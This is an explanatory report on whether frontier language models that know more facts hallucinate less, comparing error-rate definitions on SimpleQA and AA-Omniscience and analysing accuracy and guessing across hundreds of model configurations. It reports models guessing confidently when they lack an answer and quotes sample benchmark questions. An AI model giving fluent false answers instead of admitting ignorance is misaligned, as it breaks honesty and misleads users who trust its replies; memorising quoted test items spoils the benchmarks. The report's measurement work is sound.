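# Do frontier models that know more facts hallucinate less often?

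## What counts as knowing a fact, and what counts as hallucinating?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. During training it also learns many facts, and it can later answer questions about them without looking anything up. It can also give answers that are fluent, specific and false. Researchers and the companies that sell these models call such answers hallucinations, though they use the word for several different things.

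Whether frontier models (the most capable current models) hallucinate less when they know more facts depends partly on how they respond to questions they can't answer, and partly on how we count the results. We might expect a model that knows more to hallucinate less because it has fewer gaps to fill with guesses. But a model can also respond that it doesn't know. A model that knows little but usually does this can give fewer false answers than one that knows a lot but guesses whenever it lacks the answer.

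### Grading an answer from memory

The standard test is closed-book question answering, in which the model answers factual questions from what it learned in training, without search, tools or supplied documents. Testers favour short questions with a single answer because these are easy to grade. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 6,000 specialist questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. One typical example asks for the heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

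A reply of "24.8" is correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply of "25" is partly correct, because it is accurate but less detailed than the question demands. If the model replies that it cannot be certain without checking a reliable source, it has abstained, and the grade is "not attempted". A second language model grades each reply by comparing it with the reference answer. Jackson and colleagues tell each model beforehand to answer only if it is confident, and explain that abstaining is better than being wrong.

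SimpleQA, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2024, draws the lines a little differently. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 questions and three grades, with no credit for a near miss. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. If a model names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored and that it isn't sure, the reply counts as incorrect, because the second name contradicts the reference answer. Hedging doesn't count as abstaining, which requires the model to withhold the answer altogether, for instance by suggesting that the user look it up.

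### Three error rates from one set of answers

Suppose a model takes a 100-question test. It answers 40 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 30. A question counts as attempted if the model commits to an answer, right or wrong, so this model attempted 70. We can calculate five figures from these counts.

| Measure | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers as a share of all questions | 40 / 100 = 40% |
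| Error rate when answering | wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 30 / 70 = 43% |
| Guessing rate on missed questions | wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 30 / 60 = 50% |
| Overall error rate | wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30 / 100 = 30% |
| Net score | percentage correct minus percentage wrong | 40 − 30 = +10 |

The same model thus has a "hallucination rate" of 43%, 50% or 30%, depending on which definition a paper uses. The error rate when answering measures how far a user can trust an answer the model gives. The guessing rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it did not get right. The overall error rate is the share of all questions in the test that the model answered wrongly, and a model can lower it either by learning more or by declining to answer more often.

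Wei and colleagues report the complement of the first rate, "correct given attempted", which is the share of attempted questions that a model gets right. For the model in the table, that would be 57%. Artificial Analysis uses the second rate. The current edition of its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by the total of incorrect answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

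Developers often prefer the third measure, the share of all questions answered wrongly, in the system cards they publish about testing new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the earlier model o4-mini an accuracy of 24% and a hallucination rate of 75% on SimpleQA. That leaves only 1% for abstentions, so the hallucination rate must be a share of all questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* confirms this by listing a 1% abstention rate for o4-mini. It also lists gpt-5-thinking-mini, a newer model with almost the same accuracy (22%), which abstained on 52% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 26%. On the Artificial Analysis formula, the same answers would give o4-mini a rate of about 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 33%. Counting only the questions each model answered, their error rates are roughly 76% and 54%.

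In that comparison, the newer model does better on every rate, and only the size of its lead changes. In other comparisons, the choice of rate changes which model does better. In tests by Wei and colleagues in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 19.6% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, and hardly ever abstained. Haiku's overall error rate was therefore about a third of GPT-4o's. Haiku also guessed less when it didn't get the right answer, giving a wrong answer instead of abstaining about 21% of the time, against 98% for GPT-4o. But when Haiku answered, it was wrong nearly 80% of the time, compared with a little over 60% for GPT-4o. Any claim that GPT-4o, the more knowledgeable model, hallucinated more or less than Haiku therefore needs to specify the rate.

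The GPT-5 card also uses "hallucination rate" for the percentage of factual claims that contain an error in replies to prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "response-level hallucination rate", the share of replies with any error, on conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes. Neither figure comes from a closed-book test, and neither can be converted into the rates in the table.

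None of these rates estimates how often a model errs in ordinary use. SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models was wrong, and Jackson and colleagues also screened their questions for difficulty. OpenAI likewise expects error rates in its flagged conversations to be much higher than in everyday traffic. A 60% rate on such a test applies only to hard questions, and a comparison between two models is sound only if both took the same test under the same instructions.

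The net score combines correct and wrong answers into a single number. Wei and colleagues suggested giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for an abstention, and deducting a penalty of *p* points for a wrong answer. With *p* = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right, and the model in the table would score 40 − 270 = −230. Jackson and colleagues set *p* = 1, so a model scores zero when it gives as many right answers as wrong ones. They called the result the Omniscience Index, and Artificial Analysis now calls it the net score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the same quantity on the public part of the benchmark, as a fraction instead of a percentage.

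The choice of penalty is a judgement about how much worse a false answer is than none, and Wei and colleagues admit that it is somewhat arbitrary. A doctor checking a dose would presumably want a penalty much higher than 1. Models can also reach the same net score in different ways. A model that answers ten questions in a hundred, all correctly, and declines the other ninety has the same +10 as the model in the table. One that declines every question scores zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original 2025 comparison. Partly correct answers don't affect the net score, but they count as misses in the denominator of the guessing rate. If the grader marked ten of the table's thirty wrong answers as near misses, the net score would rise from 10 to 20 and the guessing rate would fall from 50% to 33%, with no change in what the model wrote.

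### What accuracy leaves out

Nearly all of these comparisons use accuracy to measure knowledge, which can overstate what a model knows because some guesses are right. An old correction for multiple-choice tests assumes that a model knows a share *k* of the facts and picks at random on the rest, with a chance *c* of being right. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so *k* = (accuracy − *c*) / (1 − *c*). *CLADE* (2026) applies this formula to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, which had to pick the right disease for a drug from five options. On facts that the drug's Wikipedia article did not name, the model was right 25.1% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The formula gives an estimate of about 6% for the share of these facts the model knew.

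The correction assumes blind guessing, but a model that can rule out two of the five diseases will beat chance without knowing the answer. Lucky guesses are much rarer on open questions such as those in SimpleQA, which offer no list of options. Still, about a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and a model with only a rough idea of a singer's career can sometimes guess the right year for an album.

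A grader who sees only the answer cannot tell a lucky guess from knowledge. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) addresses this by pairing each prompt with two hidden versions of the missing information. The model cannot tell which version applies, and the same answer is right in the first and wrong in the second. In 64 cases where the model needed further evidence, it gave 21 final answers without it, of which eleven were right and ten were wrong. The even split results from the design and does not measure how often guesses succeed in general. But a plain accuracy score would have counted the eleven right answers as facts the model knew, even though it had no grounds for them.

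Accuracy can also understate knowledge, since a model may have stored a fact and still fail to produce it. A model that can tell you that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may fail to answer which famous band first played there. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines encoding a fact and knowing it separately. The paper's tests ask each question eight times, and the model passes if more than half of its gradable replies are correct. A model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that show it the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the fact appears. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four ordinary questions about it, which are worded differently and include two in each direction.

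Calderon and colleagues ran 13 models on 2,150 facts. The strongest, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, encoded 95–98% of them. The same models failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they had to answer at once, and 11–12% when they could first work through intermediate steps (thinking). Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one pass in two, but as known only after four in four. The definitions can't explain all of it, because the gap is far larger for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63% of the obscure facts it had encoded, against 85% of the popular ones.

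*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) notes that the literature has no well-defined notion of knowledge for language models, and proposes a still looser one that does not depend on any single answer. It pairs correct answers with plausible wrong ones and measures the share of pairs in which the model gives the correct answer the higher score. The score can be external, taken from the probabilities the model assigns to its own output, or internal, taken from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Across three open models of modest size and about 1,700 questions, the internal score found on average 40% more knowledge than the external one, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

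That last result depends on a classifier that the researchers trained, and a fact that no question brings out is of little use to the person asking. For most purposes, accuracy is probably the sense of knowledge that matters. But the result does affect how to interpret the guessing rate, which Artificial Analysis describes as measuring how often a model answers wrongly when it should have refused or admitted to not knowing. Some of the missed questions in its denominator will concern facts that the model holds and could have recalled under another wording or with more thinking, so it is safer to call these questions "missed" than "unknown".

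### Errors of memory and errors of reading

A model can also make errors when the relevant text is in its input. For example, when summarising an article, it may add a claim that the article does not contain. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) calls this intrinsic hallucination, meaning that the output is inconsistent with the input. In extrinsic hallucination, the output is inconsistent with the model's training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it.

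Bang and colleagues go further and separate factual error from hallucination. On their view, a model whose training text ends before 2024 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but has not hallucinated, because its answer agrees with what it learned. The distinction is reasonable in principle but hard to apply, because outsiders can seldom inspect a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues have to assume that the data includes Wikipedia. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience compare answers with references and count every false one, whatever its origin. All the rates in the table use this broader sense of hallucination.

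Faithfulness to a document needs its own test, because a model can become more faithful while giving more wrong answers from memory. Separately from its closed-book results, Anthropic measures "input hallucination", in which a model misrepresents the contents of files, the output of tools or what the user said earlier. In Anthropic's audit, Claude Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than earlier Claude models. On the closed-book questions, it abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones. A good score for summarising documents is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will answer questions from memory.

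## Would more knowledge lower the error rate if nothing else changed?

If a developer taught a language model more facts without changing how it behaves when it doesn't know an answer, some of its hallucination rates would fall and one would stay the same. Simple algebra shows why, and also what pattern to expect in published scores if knowledge doesn't affect how readily models guess.

### Knowing, guessing and abstaining

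OpenAI compares language models that guess when uncertain to students facing hard exam questions. We can describe such a model with three numbers. Let *k* be the share of test questions whose answers the model knows, and assume it answers all of these correctly. Let *g* be the share of the remaining questions that it guesses on, and *s* the chance that a guess is right. The model abstains on the rest.

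The questions it doesn't know make up 1 − *k* of the test. It guesses at a share *g* of them, so guesses make up (1 − *k*)*g* of the test, and a share *s* of the guesses succeed. That gives three possible outcomes, which add up to 1:

- correct = *k* + (1 − *k*)*gs*
- wrong = (1 − *k*)*g*(1 − *s*)
- abstained = (1 − *k*)(1 − *g*)

To get the error rate when answering, we divide the wrong answers by all the attempts:

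error rate when answering = (1 − *k*)*g*(1 − *s*) / (*k* + (1 − *k*)*g*)

To get the guessing rate on missed questions, we divide the same wrong answers by everything the model did not get right, which is (1 − *k*)(1 − *gs*). The factor 1 − *k* now appears above and below the line, and it cancels:

guessing rate on missed questions = *g*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *gs*)

The formula no longer depends on how much the model knows. When the answer is a surname or an exact date, a blind guess almost never succeeds, so *s* is close to 0 and the guessing rate is approximately *g*. If a model learned more of the facts on the test but stayed equally willing to guess at the rest, its guessing rate would not change.

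The error rate when answering does move. With *s* = 0 it becomes (1 − *k*)*g* / (*k* + (1 − *k*)*g*), which falls as *k* rises, because the model has more right answers to give and fewer gaps to guess at. Here are three imaginary models, with *s* = 0 throughout:

| Measure | Formula | Cautious, knows little (*k* = 0.2, *g* = 0.3) | Bold, knows much (*k* = 0.6, *g* = 0.9) | Cautious, knows much (*k* = 0.6, *g* = 0.3) |
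|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *k* | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Error rate when answering | (1 − *k*)*g* / (*k* + (1 − *k*)*g*) | 55% | 38% | 17% |
| Guessing rate on missed questions | *g* | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| Overall error rate | (1 − *k*)*g* | 24% | 36% | 12% |
| Net score | *k* − (1 − *k*)*g* | −4 | +24 | +48 |

An answer from the bold model is more likely to be true than one from the cautious model that knows little. But the bold model is three times as likely to answer anyway when it doesn't know, and it gives 50% more wrong answers over the whole test. The last column shows the developer's thought experiment, in which the cautious model has learned more but behaves the same way when it doesn't know. Its error rate when it answers drops from 55% to 17%.

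### The choice of rate decides the correlation

A fourth hypothetical model knows 20% of the answers and guesses at 90% of the rest, so it is wrong on 78% of its attempts. Knowledge and willingness to guess are unrelated by construction in this group of four, since each level of knowledge is paired once with each guessing rate. Accuracy nevertheless correlates at −0.87 with the error rate when answering and −0.53 with the overall error rate, but its correlation with the guessing rate on missed questions is exactly zero. The same four models therefore seem to show that knowledgeable models hallucinate far less when judged by the error rate when answering, but no less when judged by the guessing rate.

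The relation between accuracy and the error rate when answering is so strong that it can hide a large change in behaviour. With *s* = 0, a model gives *g*(1 − *k*)/*k* wrong answers for each right one. Raising *k* from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts (1 − *k*)/*k* from 4 to two thirds, so the guessing rate would have to rise sixfold to cancel the gain. If the guessing rate climbed from 15% to 80% over a series of models with that same rise in *k*, the error rate when answering would still fall slightly, from 38% to 35%.

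If a model never abstains, its error rate when answering is 1 minus its accuracy. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) find that most of the leading models they plot refuse so rarely on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, that their accuracy on attempted questions is almost the same as their accuracy on all questions. For these models, a falling error rate when answering shows almost nothing beyond the rise in accuracy.

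In these formulas, accuracy rises with *g* whenever a guess has any chance of success, but so does the error rate when answering, so more guessing improves one score and worsens the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which reports both accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, notes that guessing is the best strategy for the first, while the second favours hedging. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* scores knowledge and guessing separately. In its Intelligence Index, an average over nine evaluations, accuracy on AA-Omniscience carries 10% of the weight and 1 minus the guessing rate carries 5%. In the terms used here that is 10*k* + 5(1 − *g*), so a one-point gain in knowledge offsets a two-point rise in guessing. The bold model in the table would score 6.5 of the 15 available points and the cautious, ignorant one 5.5.

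*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) proves that thinking for longer cannot raise a model's accuracy above a limit set by the information it already has. If a question has *m* equally likely candidate answers, accuracy is at most (*I* + log 2) / log *m*, where *I* is the information the model has about the answer. Since wrong answers equal attempts minus right answers, this also sets a minimum number of wrong answers for any given number of attempts. With 1,024 candidates, which is ten bits of uncertainty, a model with two bits of relevant information cannot exceed an accuracy of (2 + 1)/10, or 30%. If it answers 90% of such questions, it must get at least 60% of all the questions wrong, however long it thinks.

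Recall tests by Calderon and colleagues showed that longer thinking can still bring a model nearer to its ceiling. So *k* has to stand for the answers a model can produce under the test conditions, and the same model may have a lower *k* with thinking switched off.

### Successful guesses count as knowledge

Accuracy includes lucky guesses as well as answers a model knows, so it rises with guessing even if how much the model knows is unrelated to how often it guesses.

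An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) shows how large the effect can be. A student takes a multiple-choice exam with four options per question and guesses whenever they don't know the answer, so *g* = 1 and *s* = 0.25. If the student knows 20% of the answers, the mark is 40%, and half of the right answers are lucky guesses. If the student knows 80%, the mark is 85%, and only about 6% of the right answers are lucky guesses. Guessing adds more to the weaker student's mark because that student has more questions to guess at.

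If *g* varies as well, the bias makes models that guess more look more knowledgeable. Suppose two models both know 40% of the answers, and one in ten of their guesses is right. If one guesses at 20% of the questions it doesn't know and the other at 90%, the first scores 41.2% and the second 45.4%. A chart of many such pairs would show accuracy and guessing rising together.

The size of this distortion depends on *s*. Suppose that across a large group of models, *k* averages 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points, *g* averages 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the two are unrelated. If 5% of guesses succeed, accuracy and the guessing rate will correlate at about 0.05, which is too weak to notice. If 25% succeed, as on the four-option exam, the correlation is about 0.27. The distortion is therefore minor on short open questions, unless models have a partial idea of the answer.

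Two models tested in *KGHaluBench* (2026) show the difficulty. The benchmark draws its questions from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them, and classifies each response as a fit with the entity's description, a hallucination or an abstention. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave fitting responses 38.8% of the time, which *KGHaluBench* takes as a sign of equal breadth of knowledge. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of all questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more. In the terms used here, their guessing rates on missed questions (*g*) were about 49% and 96%. But the two models may not have equal *k*, because Gemma attempted about 97% of the questions and Llama about 69%. If even a few of Gemma's extra attempts were right by luck, Gemma knew less than Llama and only appeared to match it.

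Caution can also lower accuracy directly, when a model withholds answers it would have got right. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran five open models on SimpleQA under four system prompts (standing instructions to the model), ranging from encouraging answers to encouraging refusals. Between the run with the fewest refusals and the run with the most, accuracy fell by 80% of its average value. The models knew the same things in every run, but if each run were plotted as a separate model, the ones that guessed more would appear more knowledgeable.

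Because both effects push in the same direction, we should expect a modest positive correlation between accuracy and the guessing rate even if knowledge had no influence on guessing. Only a correlation well above that would suggest that more knowledgeable models guess more readily.

### Each model misses different questions

The formulas treat *g* as one number for each model, but a model's willingness to guess probably varies from question to question. The guessing rate on missed questions is also measured on a different set of questions for each model.

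Suppose a test has 60 familiar questions and 40 obscure ones. A weak model knows 20 of the familiar ones and misses the other 80 questions. A strong model knows all 60 familiar ones and misses the 40 obscure ones. Both models guess at 80% of the familiar questions they miss, because they have some information about the subject, and at 30% of the obscure ones. The weak model gives 32 + 12 = 44 wrong answers on its 80 missed questions, a guessing rate of 55%. The strong model gives 12 on its 40, a rate of 30%. The strong model appears much better at declining to answer when it doesn't know, but the whole difference comes from which questions each model missed.

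The bias could just as easily run the other way. Models tend to guess on some hard questions, such as those that ask for the exact day a well-known album reached a sales mark. If these make up most of what a strong model misses, its measured guessing rate will be too high. In general, we can say only that the questions the stronger model misses are harder on average.

The way testers choose questions adds to the problem. Wei and colleagues screened SimpleQA with OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if a model answered it wrongly rather than abstaining. This probably makes GPT-4 models look more inclined to guess than they would on randomly chosen questions, and makes other developers' models, which were not used in the screening, look more restrained by comparison. Wei and colleagues did confirm that Anthropic's Claude models also scored low, but that check concerns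 the difficulty of the questions and cannot rule out a bias in the guessing rate.

Changing the question set also changes the two rates by different amounts. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy to separate models, and most models' net scores fell although the models were unchanged. The bold model in the table has 60 right answers, 36 wrong ones and 4 abstentions. If 30 of the questions it knows were removed, it would have 30, 36 and 4. Its guessing rate on missed questions would still be 90%, because every question it missed would remain, but its error rate when answering would rise from 38% to 55% and its net score would fall from +24 to about −9. Unlike the error rate when answering, the guessing rate does not depend on how many easy questions the testers included, but it is measured on a different set of questions for each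 model.

Comparing models question by question would help. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) tested all 1,653 pairs among 58 models twice on the same scores, once matching the two models item by item and once ignoring which item each score came from. The matched analysis separated 54 pairs, about 3%, and the unmatched analysis separated none. The improvement is small, but the method suggests a fairer way to compare guessing, which is to measure how often each model guessed on the questions both missed. In the invented test above, those are the 40 obscure questions, and both models guess at 30% of them, as they should. However, this comparison covers only the hardest part of the test and leaves out the questions on which the weaker model's habits matter most.

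### What a correlation can reveal about knowledge awareness

The know-or-guess account assumes that every question is either known or unknown and that models make no mistakes on the ones they know. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested something close to this assumption by asking models to choose between two candidate scientists. It also asked two separate questions to check whether the model knew the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. The model listed as Claude-low answered both correctly for 76% of the choices but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. Those wrong choices made up 61% of its errors.

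Using a fact to choose between two people is harder than reciting it, so the 19% would probably be lower on a test like SimpleQA. But even with a small slip rate, *k* no longer cancels out. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer on 5% of the questions whose answers it knows, and guesses at 30% of the rest. If it knows 20% of the answers, its guessing rate on missed questions is 31%. If it knows 90%, the rate is 52%, because slips now account for nearly a third of the questions it misses, and every slip counts as a guess. A very knowledgeable model can therefore appear more prone to guessing even if it guesses no more often when it doesn't know the answer.

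The line between known and unknown is also blurred. Yona and colleagues simulate a model that is wrong on 25% of its answers and well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Its right and wrong answers still overlap heavily in confidence, so to cut its errors to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Knowledge awareness here means discrimination, the ability to tell *which* answers are wrong, and calibration doesn't guarantee it. A model that gave every answer 60% confidence and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination.

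A model's guessing rate depends on both its ability to spot its own errors and its answering threshold, the level of confidence below which it abstains. If more accurate models have lower guessing rates, they may be better at spotting their errors, but their developers may instead have trained them to be more cautious, or the questions they miss may simply be ones that discourage guessing. A lack of correlation is equally hard to interpret, because a lower threshold could offset better error-spotting. A negative correlation between accuracy and the error rate when answering is even weaker evidence, because higher accuracy lowers that error rate even if the guessing rate stays the same. A flat or positive relation would be surprising, and would mean that the guessing rate was rising with accuracy by enough to cancel this effect.

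Studying one model's scores more closely can't settle the matter either. Suppose two models each take a 100-question test, give 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and abstain on the other 40 questions. Every rate defined in this report is the same for both. If they then had to answer the questions they declined, one might get 4 right and the other 24. The first model had mostly declined questions it could not answer. The second was right on 67% of the questions it chose to answer and would have been right on 60% of those it declined, so its refusals were close to random.

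This second round of questioning is the basis of the Refusal Index, which Pan and colleagues propose as a measure of knowledge awareness. They first let the model answer or refuse, then instruct it to answer everything it refused. They use both sets of results to estimate a rank correlation between the chance that the model refuses a question and the chance that it would get it wrong. A score of 1 would mean that the more likely the model is to get a question wrong, the more likely it is to refuse it. The estimate relies on a statistical assumption about how the two chances vary together, but it agreed well with a method that asks every question 100 times. It also varied less than the ordinary measures when prompts made the models more or less cautious. Across four such prompts given to the five open models, accuracy on attempted questions shifted by 49% of its average value, while the Refusal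 Index shifted by 7%.

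## Do the most accurate frontier models give fewer wrong answers?

The most accurate frontier models give fewer wrong answers than less accurate models, mainly because they answer more questions correctly. When they don't know an answer, most of them guess about as often as weaker models do. A few models released in late 2026 guess far less often, but the most accurate model is not one of them.

The best evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, because its prompt invites models to abstain and Artificial Analysis has tested hundreds of model configurations on it with the same instructions.

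### How AA-Omniscience tests a model

Artificial Analysis released the original test in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields where people are paid to get facts right, and estimate that the six domains account for 44% of US wages.

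An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources, then revised or discarded the weak ones. For example, a question asking which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had too many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depends on one particular source. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording could favour OpenAI's models, and filtering questions against particular models can distort comparisons too.

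Models are prompted to give only the answer and to admit ignorance rather than be wrong, but they aren't told how large the penalty for a wrong answer is. Under the net score, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that follows the prompt strictly might abstain unless it is nearly certain. Two models that know the same facts and are equally aware of what they don't know could therefore have quite different guessing rates because they interpret the instruction differently.

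The grader is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders better than the three other models Jackson and colleagues tried. Some of its rules affect the guessing rate. In one example, a model says it doesn't know who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct. SimpleQA is stricter about hedged answers, so a model that hedges a lot will look more restrained on AA-Omniscience than on SimpleQA. The AA-Omniscience grader is less lenient about software versions. It marks "1.5" wrong when the reference answer is NumPy 1.5.0, although a reader might call that a near miss.

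Jackson and colleagues ran each model through the questions once. Ten repeat runs on a sample of models gave almost identical net scores, so chance variation between runs is too small to explain the differences below.

### The first results

At launch, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly behind at 36% but had the best net score, 4.8. GPT-5 missed 61% of the questions and guessed on 81% of those, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions.

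| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Guessing rate on missed questions | Overall error rate | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |

The last two columns leave out partly correct answers. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate than the other two models but gave fewer wrong answers by every measure. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per hundred questions.

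Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. The third was GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model. In their launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues attribute Anthropic's lead to a low guessing rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy.

General ability was a poor guide to how accurate a model was or how often it gave wrong answers. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, two open models, did well on Artificial Analysis's broad index of reasoning, coding and other skills, but their frequent guessing gave them poor net scores on AA-Omniscience. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B scored well there, though it trailed newer models at most other tasks. The ranking also changed with the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science.

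Among open-weight models, whose parameter counts are public, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts during training. More parameters give a model more room to store facts. The guessing rate did not reliably fall as models got larger. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 because it guessed on only 51% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

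Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models show the same thing within a single family. They appear in a table of results that Jackson and colleagues had published by March 2026, on the same version of the test. These are the results with thinking switched on:

| Qwen3.5 model, by total parameters | Accuracy | Guessing rate on missed questions | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 397 billion | 31% | 89% | 66% |
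| 122 billion | 25% | 85% | 72% |
| 35 billion | 20% | 84% | 77% |
| 9 billion | 15% | 82% | 83% |
| 4 billion | 13% | 80% | 84% |

Each larger model knew more and was right more often when it answered, and it also guessed slightly more often when it didn't know the answer. A 27-billion-parameter model in the same family doesn't fit this pattern, with 21% accuracy and an 80% guessing rate, so guessing doesn't always increase with size. But there is no sign in these results that learning more facts made the models more careful.

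### Accuracy and guessing across 254 configurations

The March table lists accuracy and the guessing rate for 254 configurations, each a single model at one setting, such as with or without thinking. The averages and correlations below are this report's own calculations from the table.

| Accuracy | Configurations | Guessing rate on missed questions | Overall error rate | Error rate when answering | Error rate when answering, if all guessed on 75% of misses |
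|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or more | 15 | 74% | 40% | 46% | 47% |
| 30–40% | 20 | 75% | 48% | 57% | 58% |
| 20–30% | 76 | 76% | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| 10–20% | 117 | 79% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Under 10% | 26 | 80% | 75% | 92% | 92% |

The guessing rate barely changes across the rows. The models in the first row answered at least four times as many questions correctly as those in the last, but still guessed on 74% of the questions they missed, compared with 80% for the last row. Their error rate when answering was half as high, at 46% compared with 92%.

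The final column shows what the error rate when answering would be, given each row's average accuracy, if every model guessed on exactly 75% of the questions it missed. Models in the top row have an average accuracy of 46.3%, so they miss 53.7% of the questions. Guessing on three quarters of those would give wrong answers to 40.3% of all questions, for an error rate of 40.3 / (46.3 + 40.3), or 47%. The actual rate is 46%. In every row, the prediction is within about a percentage point of the actual average. So on average, accuracy alone explains the fall in the error rate when answering, without any improvement in caution.

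Across all 254 configurations, accuracy correlates at −0.92 with the error rate when answering, but at only −0.10 with the guessing rate on missed questions. Differences in accuracy statistically account for about 85% of the variation in the first rate and 1% in the second.

Guessing rates vary widely around these averages, from 25% for one version of Claude 4.5 Haiku to 99% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. A model's accuracy is almost useless for predicting where it falls in that range.

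The summary at the top of the same page gives Claude 4.1 Opus and its predecessor, Claude 4 Opus, the lowest guessing rate, 0%. These zeros are probably a data fault, perhaps missing values displayed as 0, so the calculation leaves both models out. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48% at launch, and neither model appears in the detailed table. If Claude 4.1 Opus had never given a wrong answer, its net score would equal its accuracy, about 36, and it would have beaten the listed leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 33.

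### The most accurate models on their own

Most of those 254 configurations are not frontier models, and many are small enough to run on a laptop. A relationship that holds only among the most accurate models could fail to show up in the full set, so they are worth testing separately.

The 30 most accurate configurations range in accuracy from 56% (Google's Gemini 3 Pro) to 32% (Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet). Among them, higher accuracy goes with a lower error rate when answering (correlation −0.74) and, more weakly, with a lower overall error rate (−0.31). Accuracy correlates at +0.29 with the guessing rate, so the frontier models that knew more were, if anything, more likely to guess.

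The positive correlation is weak evidence. With only 30 entries, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.59, and even that assumes the entries are independent, although GPT-5, for example, appears at three levels of effort. Keeping only the most accurate setting of each model leaves 21 entries and a correlation of +0.22. Removing only Gemini 3.1 Pro, which combined 55% accuracy with a guessing rate of 50%, from the 30 entries raises the correlation to +0.48. Removing only Gemini 3 Pro at high effort lowers it to +0.21. Among the ten most accurate configurations, the correlation is +0.09.

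Lucky guesses should produce a small positive correlation, since they count towards accuracy. If one guess in twenty succeeded, luck would contribute only about +0.06 among these 30, so it can't explain all of the +0.29. The rest could be chance, or it could arise because stronger models miss harder questions. The data do rule out a strong negative relationship, which we would see if frontier models became much more willing to abstain as they learned more.

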